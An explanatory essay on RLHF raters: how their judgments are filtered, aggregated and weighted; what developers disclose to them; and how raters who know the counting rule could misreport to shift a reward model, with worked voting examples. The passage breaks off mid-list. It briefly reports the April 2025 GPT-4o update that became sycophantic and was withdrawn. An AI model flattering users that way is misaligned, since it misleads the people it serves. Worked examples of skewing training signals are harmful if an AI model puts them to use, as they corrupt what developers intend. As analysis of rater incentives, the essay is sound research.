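# Should human feedback raters know how their judgments will be weighted and used?

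## What happens to a rater's judgment, and what could the rater be told about it?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays human raters to compare or score an AI model's outputs, fits a statistical model to their judgments, and then trains the AI to produce outputs that the statistical model scores highly. Raters are also called annotators, labelers or contractors.

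RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one stage of training among several. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it within post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In other stages, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it when a program confirms that an answer is right, as in mathematics. Human judgments are most useful where no program can do that, for instance on tone. Developers also collect comparisons from AI judges, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the newest models.

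Telling raters how the developer will weight and use their judgments may improve their work, if people do a task better when they know what it is for. But it may also let raters skew the result by misreporting their judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a paper on machine learning and voting theory, states that "Annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule." The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many raters' judgments into one training signal. The support for this claim is a theoretical result that an incentive to misreport can exist, which does not show that actual raters behave strategically.

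### One judgment, step by step

Suppose five raters compare answers A and B to the same question. Two prefer A and three prefer B. What happens to a vote for A?

Someone first checks the rater's judgment. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of ratings, each annotation went through automated checks and at least two human reviews. The vendor threw out the work of raters it did not trust and raters who kept disagreeing with the others. These exclusions and later filtering removed about half of all annotations.

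The developer then combines the remaining votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's rule for a later dataset. Three to five raters score each pair of responses from −3 (the first, A, is much better) to 3 (the second, B, is much better), with no zero. The researchers keep the three scores that are closest together, average them and round. They discard the pair if those three scores span more than two points, and leave it out of training if the average rounds to zero. For example, if two raters prefer A and give −2 and −1, and three prefer B and give 1, 2 and 2, the rule drops both votes for A. The remaining scores average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair is recorded as B being better. A plain average of all five scores would have been 0.4, which rounds to zero, and the pair would have been left out of training.

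So the rule matters whenever raters disagree, which they often do. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, and finds that raters split on which response was better in about 39% of them, even after setting aside cases where everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference. A bare majority vote hides this disagreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that the usual training methods treat a 3–2 result exactly like a 5–0 result.

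Next comes the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has some hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with noise. Writing r_A and r_B for the two scores:

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

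The probability that answer A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winning answer. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. This method is still standard, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same objective to test ways of weighting training data.

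Now suppose the developer feeds in all five votes with equal weight. A has 40% of them, so for this pair taken alone the best-fitting gap is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and B scores higher. If the two raters who prefer A count double, they supply four votes out of seven. A's share rises to 57%, the best-fitting gap becomes ln(4/3), about +0.29, and A scores higher even though nobody has changed their mind. In a real run the developer fits one reward model to thousands of pairs at once, so a single pair has very little effect. But this kind of weight is assigned to the rater, so it applies to everything she labels.

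Doubling is a made-up figure, but a plausible one. Huang and colleagues infer the answers from all the raters' labels, estimate each rater's reliability by how often their labels match those answers, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. On MultiPref, most raters' reliability scores fall between 0.5 and 0.8. The step that measures how firmly reliable raters agree weights votes in proportion to these scores, so two raters at 0.8 would just outweigh three at 0.5 (1.6 against 1.5). *RE-PO* (2025) also learns a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 raters and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. Both are research methods. It is hard to tell how far the leading companies do this with their own raters, since Lambert describes the collection of preference data as among the most opaque parts of the process.

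Last, the developer trains the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.) Weights matter here too, because developers combine several reward signals. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that this and other changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' clicks were probably honest, but their weight relative to the other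 signals caused a problem that OpenAI had not foreseen.

### Five things a developer could disclose

"Telling raters how their judgments are used" can mean at least five different things:

1. The training use: whether the judgment will train a model, evaluate one, or help decide whether to release it.
2. The criteria and their order of priority: what "better" means, by whose standard, and which consideration wins when, say, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.
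3. The aggregation rule: majority, mean, median or something more elaborate, including what happens to ties and outliers.
4. The rater's own weight: how much her judgment counts compared with a colleague's.
5. Scoring and pay: how the developer or its vendor grades the rater, perhaps with gold questions (tasks with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones), and what the grade does to her pay or her place in the pool.

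A developer can disclose any of these without the others. For example, a rater who hears only that her answers will train a chatbot doesn't know whether the outlier filter will discard her vote when she disagrees with the majority.

Theorists worry most about disclosing the aggregation rule, but knowing the rule is not enough to exploit it. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006), a paper on the ethics of strategic voting, says that a manipulator ordinarily needs to know her own preferences, everybody else's preferences, and the technical working of the voting procedure. Disclosing the rule supplies only the last of these. Whether a rater can guess the other raters' preferences depends on the workplace. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, averaging perhaps 20 or 30 judgments each on the pairs in the final dataset, and it is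 hard to see how any of them could have known what the others would say. About 40 contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In a group that small, a rater may form a fair idea of her colleagues' tastes, and she supplies a far larger share of the data.

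A rater's own weight is also awkward to disclose because, under a scheme like that of Huang and colleagues, the developer calculates it from the finished labels. Before she starts, the developer can tell her the formula but not the number. A rater who later saw a low number would naturally take it as a judgment of her work, even though it might mainly reflect how few pairs she had labeled. The researchers gave that as the main reason some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4.

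### Three roles for a rater

What a rater should know, and what would count as misusing that knowledge, depends on her role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. If the designers think a rater got the tone wrong, they can overrule her, because the aim is to reproduce their taste. InstructGPT mostly worked this way. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

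In the evidence role, raters inform the designers about a fact, such as whether a model has given the right dosage for a medicine. A designer who ignores a knowledgeable rater in this role makes a factual mistake. The fact can also be social, such as whether a community finds certain song lyrics offensive. In that case, a split vote is part of the finding rather than noise to average away.

In the authority role, raters decide on behalf of the public. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks whether the chatbot should refuse is a matter for democratic input. The raters' votes bind the developer because the raters represent the public. This requires a random or representative sample of the population and a developer that has agreed to accept the result. Most paid raters probably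 work without either condition in place.

Raters often cannot tell which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater reading this would not know whether to go by company policy, her own understanding of the words, or the community's. Some disagreement in rating data may come from raters answering different questions.

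### Gaming, and what only looks like it

We can then say that a rater in any of the three roles games the process when she departs from what that role requires in order to change the outcome or improve her own reward.

On the question of tone, the rater's role is extension. A rater who likes the excited style but marks the neutral one because the designers want it is doing her job, even though she records a preference she does not have. If she marks the excited style because she wants the product to sound that way, she is gaming, even if her taste is sincere. On the dosage question, the developer wants her belief about the dose. If she knows the dose is right but marks it wrong, hoping to train the model out of giving medical advice, she is gaming, even if she is right that the model should stop.

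The authority role is harder. Imagine a representative panel choosing among three policies for political questions: answer plainly, answer with caveats, or refuse. One member prefers plain answers but sees that this option cannot win, so she votes for caveats to keep refusal from winning. Dowding and van Hees discuss supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US election, and they call this kind of vote sincere manipulation because the voter wants the option she votes for, given what is feasible. They argue that strategic voting is often healthy in a democracy because it gives people a reason to understand the procedure and learn about one another. They are troubled by unequal information. If they are right, explaining the rule to only some members of a panel would do more damage than explaining it to all of them. But their argument is about citizens voting, and it does not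 justify strategic judgments by a contractor in the extension role.

A developer will struggle to recognize gaming from the data alone. If a rater thinks A is the better answer but clicks B, the file shows only a vote for B, not her reason.

A rater may be misreporting strategically, giving a judgment she does not hold in order to change the outcome or her own reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Each rater has a true reward function, which represents how much she values any given output. An honest rater's labels follow from it, with Bradley-Terry noise. A strategic rater labels as if she had a different reward function, because the resulting model will suit her true one better. The definition covers her whole pattern of answers rather than single answers, since a rater who reverses one answer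 may only be correcting a slip. The paper also distinguishes strategic raters from the attackers in research on data corruption, which assumes that somebody has tampered with a fraction of the samples. The paper's raters care only about the final model, so the formal definition excludes a rater who copies the likely majority answer to protect her pay, though she is also misreporting.

A rater may give odd labels because she is careless or has no real view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever is in front of them. In experiments on two rating datasets, removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An effect this large can occur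 without any motive, so a developer that finds odd labels after telling raters how their judgments will be used should not assume that the raters are gaming the system.

A rater who finds response A more informative may still choose B because she is following instructions. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines required raters of multilingual tasks to penalize a response in the wrong language, so she would be correct to choose B if A was in English when the task called for another language. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values.

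A rater may also be teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person showing a robot where it may walk. The robot knows that pavement is allowed and has to work out whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking to her destination (the literal human) takes either route, while a person who wants the robot to learn (the pedagogic human) deliberately crosses the grass. Her choice is exaggerated, but it helps the robot reach the right conclusion. A rater does something similar when she marks a slight improvement as a large one so that the model will learn from it. This can go wrong if the developer misjudges which kind of person is rating. A robot that expects teaching will see a literal walker on the pavement and conclude too confidently that grass is forbidden. A rater can teach in this sense only if she knows that a model will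 learn from her answers and has some idea of how the developer interprets them. She would need much of the same knowledge to game the ratings.

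## What are raters told today?

Most raters know that their work will improve an AI system, and many get long instructions on what a good answer looks like. There is far less evidence that developers tell raters how their judgments are combined or how much weight each rater's judgments get.

A developer may publish information for researchers without telling its raters, or tell its raters without publishing it, so gaps in this record are easy to misread. HelpSteer3-Preference is the best case for separating what raters were told from what researchers were told, because Wang and colleagues published both NVIDIA's guidelines for raters and its method for processing their scores.

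The paper explains that the method keeps the three closest scores and drops the others, but the guidelines only explain, at length, how to choose a score. They also omit a rule that seems especially important. Instead of giving one of the six scores, raters could mark that neither response was valid, and the guidelines asked them to save this option for egregious cases. The guidelines didn't tell them that NVIDIA deletes a pair if even one rater picks this option, even if four colleagues scored the pair normally.

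A curious rater might have found this out. Annotation began around August 2024, and in October NVIDIA released an earlier dataset that used the same procedure. But she would have needed to know that her client was NVIDIA and to read its papers.

Raters may also have been told more than the guidelines say. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed them. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near −2 and 2, while Translated's raters clustered around a slight preference. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, though Translated's prompts may have been easier. Either way, NVIDIA was guessing at what a vendor had told the raters whose scores it used.

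### What the work is for

The vendors obtained consent to model training from every HelpSteer3-Preference rater. A rater can give such consent without learning which company will train the model or whether her scores will also be used to test a model.

Meta gave its raters a slightly fuller statement for Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, collected in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) includes the exact instructions, where raters read that their input "will help shape the future of AI-generated content". This gives them a reason to care, but it doesn't name a model or distinguish training from evaluation. Meta could hardly have been specific, since it was collecting the data to give away, and whoever downloads the dataset decides how to use it.

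OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT raters varied with the task. OpenAI told raters who scored outputs for toxicity that it wanted to evaluate how good its models were at producing non-toxic text. For ordinary prompts, the published extract of the instructions covers the task and the criteria but not how the ratings would be used. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who both produced the training comparisons and carried out the main evaluations, so the same person's judgments could serve either use.

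The most detailed account of current rating work at a leading company comes from a leak. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media on internal guides, Slack channels and a rating system that OpenAI's contractors use. Hundreds of these contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique possible replies to help improve ChatGPT's answers. They clearly know which product they are working on, and may know more about the process than the people whose conversations they read. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analyzing their chats.

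Other raters don't know whose model they are working on. In *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) follows a writer he calls Katya, who took a job through Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on her project were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Katya knew the data would train an AI because she had looked Mercor up before applying. But her managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. It was canceled within days. Her next job was to evaluate a chatbot's conversations with what seemed to be real users. She had to infer who they were from the conversations, and many seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

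Long supply chains make this kind of ignorance more likely. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work vendors each. Some vendors subcontract the work. Some of the people interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report based on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers, worked for Digitive, which supplied staff to GlobalLogic, which worked for Google. These workers knew, however, that Google was the final client. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that campaigns on these conditions, produced the report with the Alphabet Workers Union and the non-profit TechEquity.

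The hypothesis that developers usually disclose the general purpose holds up fairly well, if "general" means only "this will help train or improve an AI". Vendors can hide the client's name and the particular use, but it is unclear how often they do, because Katya's is a single account and non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from describing their projects. The most likely motive is commercial secrecy, since a rival could learn a good deal from a list of what a lab is paying people to rate. If so, the hiding of a client's name isn't evidence about whether raters would answer differently if they knew it.

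### What counts as better

Developers tell raters more about the criteria than about anything else. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference rank five criteria: overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. The last two should normally have no effect on the ranking, but they can break ties. The guidelines also tie the strength of a preference to the gap between two helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, so "much better" requires a gap of at least two points. A rater who thinks two responses are equally good should slightly prefer the shorter one. Raters are unlikely to guess this last rule, and without it some would reward thoroughness and others would click at random.

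The order of priority can also change between jobs. When OpenAI collected training labels for InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. They could still choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as a loan application or medical advice.

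Suppose a user asks for a biography of an obscure chemist. Output A is a full page with several invented details, and output B is two accurate sentences and an admission that little else is known. A rater could reasonably choose A under the training instructions but should choose B under the evaluation instructions. OpenAI trained the model on labels made under one order of priorities and evaluated it using labels made under the other. It explained this partly by saying that putting harmlessness first in training would teach the model to refuse some requests, and that the right amount of refusal depends on the application. Raters needed to know the order of priorities to do either job correctly. They did not strictly need to know which job was training and which was evaluation, although the reversal would have been puzzling otherwise.

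Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI also asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the label because raters had to speculate too much about how the output would be used. Ouyang and colleagues describe narrower replacements, which ask whether the output is inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrates a protected class, or contains sexual or violent content. These were a better solution because raters could answer them from the output itself. Being more open with raters could not have fixed the original question, since OpenAI often didn't know how customers would use an output either.

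Coyne's survey of the research literature found that developers made very different choices about whose standard raters should apply. OpenAI's researchers wanted InstructGPT's raters to apply the researchers' own preferences, and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. DeepMind's raters, also in 2022, answered questions about specific rules, such as whether a reply offered financial advice. Coyne thinks many other published instructions, perhaps most, are as unclear as InstructGPT's about whose standard to apply.

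Community Alignment is an exception. Meta told raters to rely solely on their own opinions and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." It also told them not to be influenced by social media trends or news articles. These instructions would be wrong for most commercial projects, where the developer wants its own policy applied. One of the Project Lily guides instead defines an excellent response for the rater as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Contractors also have to summarize what they think the user is asking for before they rate anything. This presumably helps OpenAI distinguish raters who misread the request from those who understood it but disagreed with their colleagues.

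The documents from NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI may give too favorable a picture of the industry. Workers who spoke to CWA described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and 36% of those surveyed found their training ineffective. Raters can also know the criteria but be unable to apply them. CWA reports that raters of Google's Gemini models used to skip specialized material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

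### How the votes are combined

None of the published instructions for InstructGPT, HelpSteer3-Preference or Community Alignment explains how the developer will combine different raters' judgments. Researchers can find the procedure in the InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference papers, but Community Alignment had no single procedure.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four outputs gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The training formula averages over all the pairs from one ranking, so every ranking has the same total weight, whatever its length. A single comparison in a nine-way ranking therefore has one sixth of the weight of one in a four-way ranking. Some undisclosed rules are just technical details like this one, which seems hard for raters to exploit and which few would probably want to know.

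Zhang and colleagues released the individual choices in Community Alignment so that others could try different ways of learning from people who disagree. One user of the data might train on the majority's choice, and another might build a separate model for each group. Meta could not have announced in advance how the choices would be used because it was leaving that decision to others.

The raters whom the vendor hired did not match the intended mix of people, so Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 of the 3,603 raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. If a developer trains only on this subset, the other 1,388 raters have a weight of zero, whatever the quality of their work. Whether a rater was included depended partly on who else had signed up. Meta could have told raters at the start that this kind of selection might happen, but not what weight any of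 them would have.

Google comes closest to telling raters what a single rating can do, though its search quality raters judge search results rather than supply preferences for training a chatbot. Google has published their guidelines since 2015. The newest version listed in Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) is 182 pages long and dates from September 11, 2025. That update added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), so search raters now have guidance on judging AI text too.

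Google (2023) explained that raters use the guidelines to evaluate its ranking systems and that their ratings do not directly affect rankings. In a separate public overview, Google describes a typical test in which a rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one from the current system and one from a proposed improvement, and judges how helpful the pages are.

A rater who dislikes a website therefore can't push it down the results by marking it low. Ratings can still affect rankings indirectly, because if raters kept preferring the new version, Google would have a reason to adopt it, and the change could move many pages. Google tells raters roughly how much influence they have, but not how it calculates a verdict on the new version from thousands of ratings.

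Because the guidelines are public, website owners read them for hints on how to rank higher, and they have far more to gain from them than raters do. Giving this information only to raters would avoid that problem. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller was still reminding website owners that the document is not a guide to search ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

There is little public evidence either way for the leading companies' chatbots. The Project Lily material shows what OpenAI wants its contractors to look for, but not whether it gives some contractors' judgments more weight than others'. OpenAI may keep individual weights from them, or it may not have any. The hypothesis that developers rarely disclose aggregation rules and weights fits every case here, but for current commercial work it rests mostly on a lack of evidence.

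### How raters are graded

Raters are told some things about how the developer will check them, mainly through prohibitions. NVIDIA's guidelines strictly forbade copying AI-generated text. OpenAI evidently enforces a similar rule. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the company's thousands of contractors have lost their jobs for using AI in the work.

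Developers tell raters less about how they measure quality. In Community Alignment's training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was related to the prompt. Meta removed anyone who failed two. It also grouped raters into queues of 500 and held back each queue until its raters had passed at least 85% of their attention tests, so careless raters could delay a careful one. Later, raters had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors reviewed samples of these explanations. Over the whole project, Meta removed more than 350 people. The printed instructions cover honesty, careful reading and not rushing, but not the tests or thresholds. Raters could ask questions during training, so some may have learned about them that way.

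Vendors describe their own practice favorably. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI lists pay transparently on its platform and runs a hotline for anonymous complaints, and Translated has documented procedures for appealing against bad ratings. Workers elsewhere report less clarity. In the CWA survey, only 14% said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A union's survey of 160 people cannot establish a rate for the industry, and some respondents do other kinds of data work. But workers described similar problems in interviews. One person who had worked on several platforms said that tasks were rejected without a reason, which made it impossible to improve. A Digitive worker had no idea what the metrics were for, and got no "straight answers on what was being collected and for what".

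Raters can know their accuracy target and still be unclear about how accuracy is judged. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had a target of 97%, but the documents that were supposed to define accuracy didn't cover the range of AI responses she had to rate. A former worker on the platform Outlier complained that managers treated subjective projects as objective, and that a reviewer without her expertise could mark her down. When raters disagree for good reasons, a hidden accuracy score may lead them to guess what the reviewer thinks.

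Europe seems to have similar problems. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes 137 interviews that a team led by Ter Hoeven conducted with European data workers. Algorithms determined whether these workers got a task and sometimes what it paid, and the workers often could not tell how.

Only one of these accounts includes a reason for the secrecy. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, told CWA that workers never learn why they have been suspended, and that the platform justifies this as a way to stop scammers. She thought it punished honest workers for what dishonest ones do. The kind of gaming at issue here is cheating for pay. A scammer who learns which behavior triggers a suspension can avoid it without caring how the model turns out.

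The table separates what raters were told from what is missing from the known instructions. "Published" in the last column means that the missing information is publicly available.

| Source | Year | What was disclosed to raters | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Criteria and their order; evaluation purpose for the toxicity task | How rankings become weighted pairs (published) |
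| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Use in model training; ranked criteria | Outlier rule and one-person veto (published) |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | General purpose; instruction to use their own opinions | Attention tests and later balancing of the sample (published); no single aggregation rule existed |
| Search rater guidelines, Google | 2025 | Criteria; public statement that ratings measure systems and don't directly move pages | How ratings add up to a verdict on a change |
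| US data workers, CWA | 2025 | Metrics completely clear to 14% | Metrics somewhat or very unclear to 86%; reasons for some rejections and suspensions |
| Project Lily, Cox | 2026 | Product, criteria and steps of the task | Aggregation and weights: no public evidence either way |
| Mercor project, Dzieza | 2026 | The task itself | Client's name and the project's purpose |

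## Could a rater who knew the counting rule gain by misreporting?

In theory, a rater could usually gain by misreporting if the rule chooses among three or more possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, majority rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. If five raters compare answers A and B, a rater who prefers A can only hurt A by voting for B, so her honest vote is her best one whatever the others do.

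A third answer changes this. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from everybody's rankings of the options. If at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's top choice always wins. Under any other rule, somebody can get a result she prefers in at least one situation by ranking the options dishonestly.

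The theorem establishes that situations where a voter gains by misreporting exist, but they could be very rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) limits how rare they can be when there are three options. Unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always picks from the same two options, a random voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of gaining. "Non-negligible" is a technical term, and the chance can still shrink as the number of voters grows.

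Raters usually compare two answers at a time, but the reward model scores every answer. The outcome is therefore a choice among many, so developers are not in the safe case.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Ordinary preference learning is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. For comparison data, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts.

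At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the total penalty. If we ignore a technical correction that keeps scores from growing without limit, this happens when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins in the data. An answer with more total wins therefore needs a higher score, no matter which answers it beat. A win over a very weak answer helps as much as a win over the main rival.

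The proof assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random from all the answers, collects unlimited comparisons, and uses a reward model that can give any answer any score. If the developer compares some pairs more often than others, the reward model's ranking can differ from the Borda count's. Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to the kind of manipulation that can work than as a description of any company's system.

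Suppose three raters think A is best, then B, then C, and two raters think B is best, then A, then C. A wins by 8 points to 7. But the two B supporters can change the result by falsely ranking B first, C second and A last.

| What the raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| One B supporter ranks A last | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| Both B supporters rank A last | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
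| A's three supporters also rank B last | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

The same thing happens with pairwise comparisons. When both B supporters misreport, B still loses to A by 3 votes to 2. Their only false votes are between A and C, where A now wins by 3 to 2 instead of 5 to 0. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, B scores about 0.31 higher than A. The reward model then predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although a majority still votes for A over B. A developer that checked the votes between A and B for manipulation would find none.

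The last row of the table shows what can happen if the A supporters respond by misreporting too. A wins again, but C, which everybody considers the worst answer, finishes one point behind. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, compared eight voting rules in simulated elections and found Borda among the most vulnerable to strategic voting.

Some raters might have a sympathetic reason to misreport. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly. A low-income student could misreport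 by marking every answer that omits the grant as worse than nonsense, and this might improve the chatbot.

### Averages and medians

Manipulation can be even easier when raters give scores. Suppose five raters would honestly score an answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to her honest score. The mean is 6. If the rater whose honest score is 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.4, which is closer to what she wants. She can do this without knowing the other scores, as long as she knows that the developer takes an average and that the result will probably be below 8.

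The others can do the same. If the raters at 4 and 5 report 0, and the raters at 6, 7 and 8 all report 10, the mean is 6 again, and no rater can bring it closer to the score she believes is right by changing her own report. The exaggerations cancel out here, but a developer reading the file would see two 0s and three 10s and conclude that the raters were sharply divided.

With a median, the rater at 8 gains nothing by exaggerating. The middle score is 6 whether she reports 8 or 10. She can change it only by reporting less than 6, which would move the result further from her view. The same reasoning applies to every other rater. This works because there is a single scale and each rater prefers results closer to her own score. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply under these restrictions because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

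Discarding outliers differs from taking the median, and a rater can exploit it. In the earlier example of NVIDIA's rule, which averages the three closest scores, the raters gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2 (negative numbers favor A), and the rule recorded a 2 for B. Suppose the two raters who prefer A both report 1, a slight preference for B. The three closest scores are then 1, 1 and 1, and the rule records only a slight preference for B. The A supporters weaken the majority's verdict by pretending to agree with it, whereas their honest scores would have been discarded. A median would have recorded 1 in both cases.

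### What strategyproofness costs

A developer could try to design a training method that no rater can exploit. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined how well such a method could perform. In their model, k raters each label a fixed set of comparisons. The value a rater places on an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the AI that gives the raters the highest average value.

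One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. The AI can have a balanced style, with half a unit of each feature, or a dry style, with three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The balanced style is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1, and the dry style is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If both are honest, the developer chooses the balanced style because its total is higher. But if Ana answers as though she dislikes warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced style seems worth nothing to her and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The developer then chooses the dry style, which gives Ana 0.75 instead of 0.5 and leaves Ben with nothing.

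A single strategic rater can do much more damage under one published method, which estimates each rater's values separately and adds them up. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that she can destroy almost all the value the AI would have had. In their construction, she pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. The only option with that feature also has a tiny amount of something she does want. The AI then picks that option, which leaves everyone else with nothing for the sake of her tiny gain.

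This worst case depends on how strong a preference a rater can claim. The other raters' preferences are so mild that the strategic rater's claimed preference outweighs all of them combined. With 40 raters, hers has to look 39 times as strong as a colleague's. A method that fits a separate model to each rater can allow this, since it infers a strong preference from very consistent choices. When a developer pools all the raters' votes, as in standard RLHF, each comparison counts only once, so it is much harder for one person to outweigh 39 others.

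Removing the incentive to misreport can also lower the average value a method achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible behavior of the AI, and each voter becomes a rater who values her first choice at 1, her second at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. If the training method were strategyproof, it would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either always pick one fixed rater's favorite or choose between only two options. Suppose there are k raters and the method always picks rater 1's favorite, which all the others rank last, while they rank her second choice first. The method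 then picks an option worth about 1 in total over one worth almost k. A method that chooses between only two options does badly whenever no rater wants either of them.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. Each rater might have a different favorite that nobody else likes, while all of them share a close second choice. The lottery would never select that second choice, even though it is nearly perfect for everybody.

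A developer can avoid this bound by accepting a small incentive to misreport and making stronger assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels.
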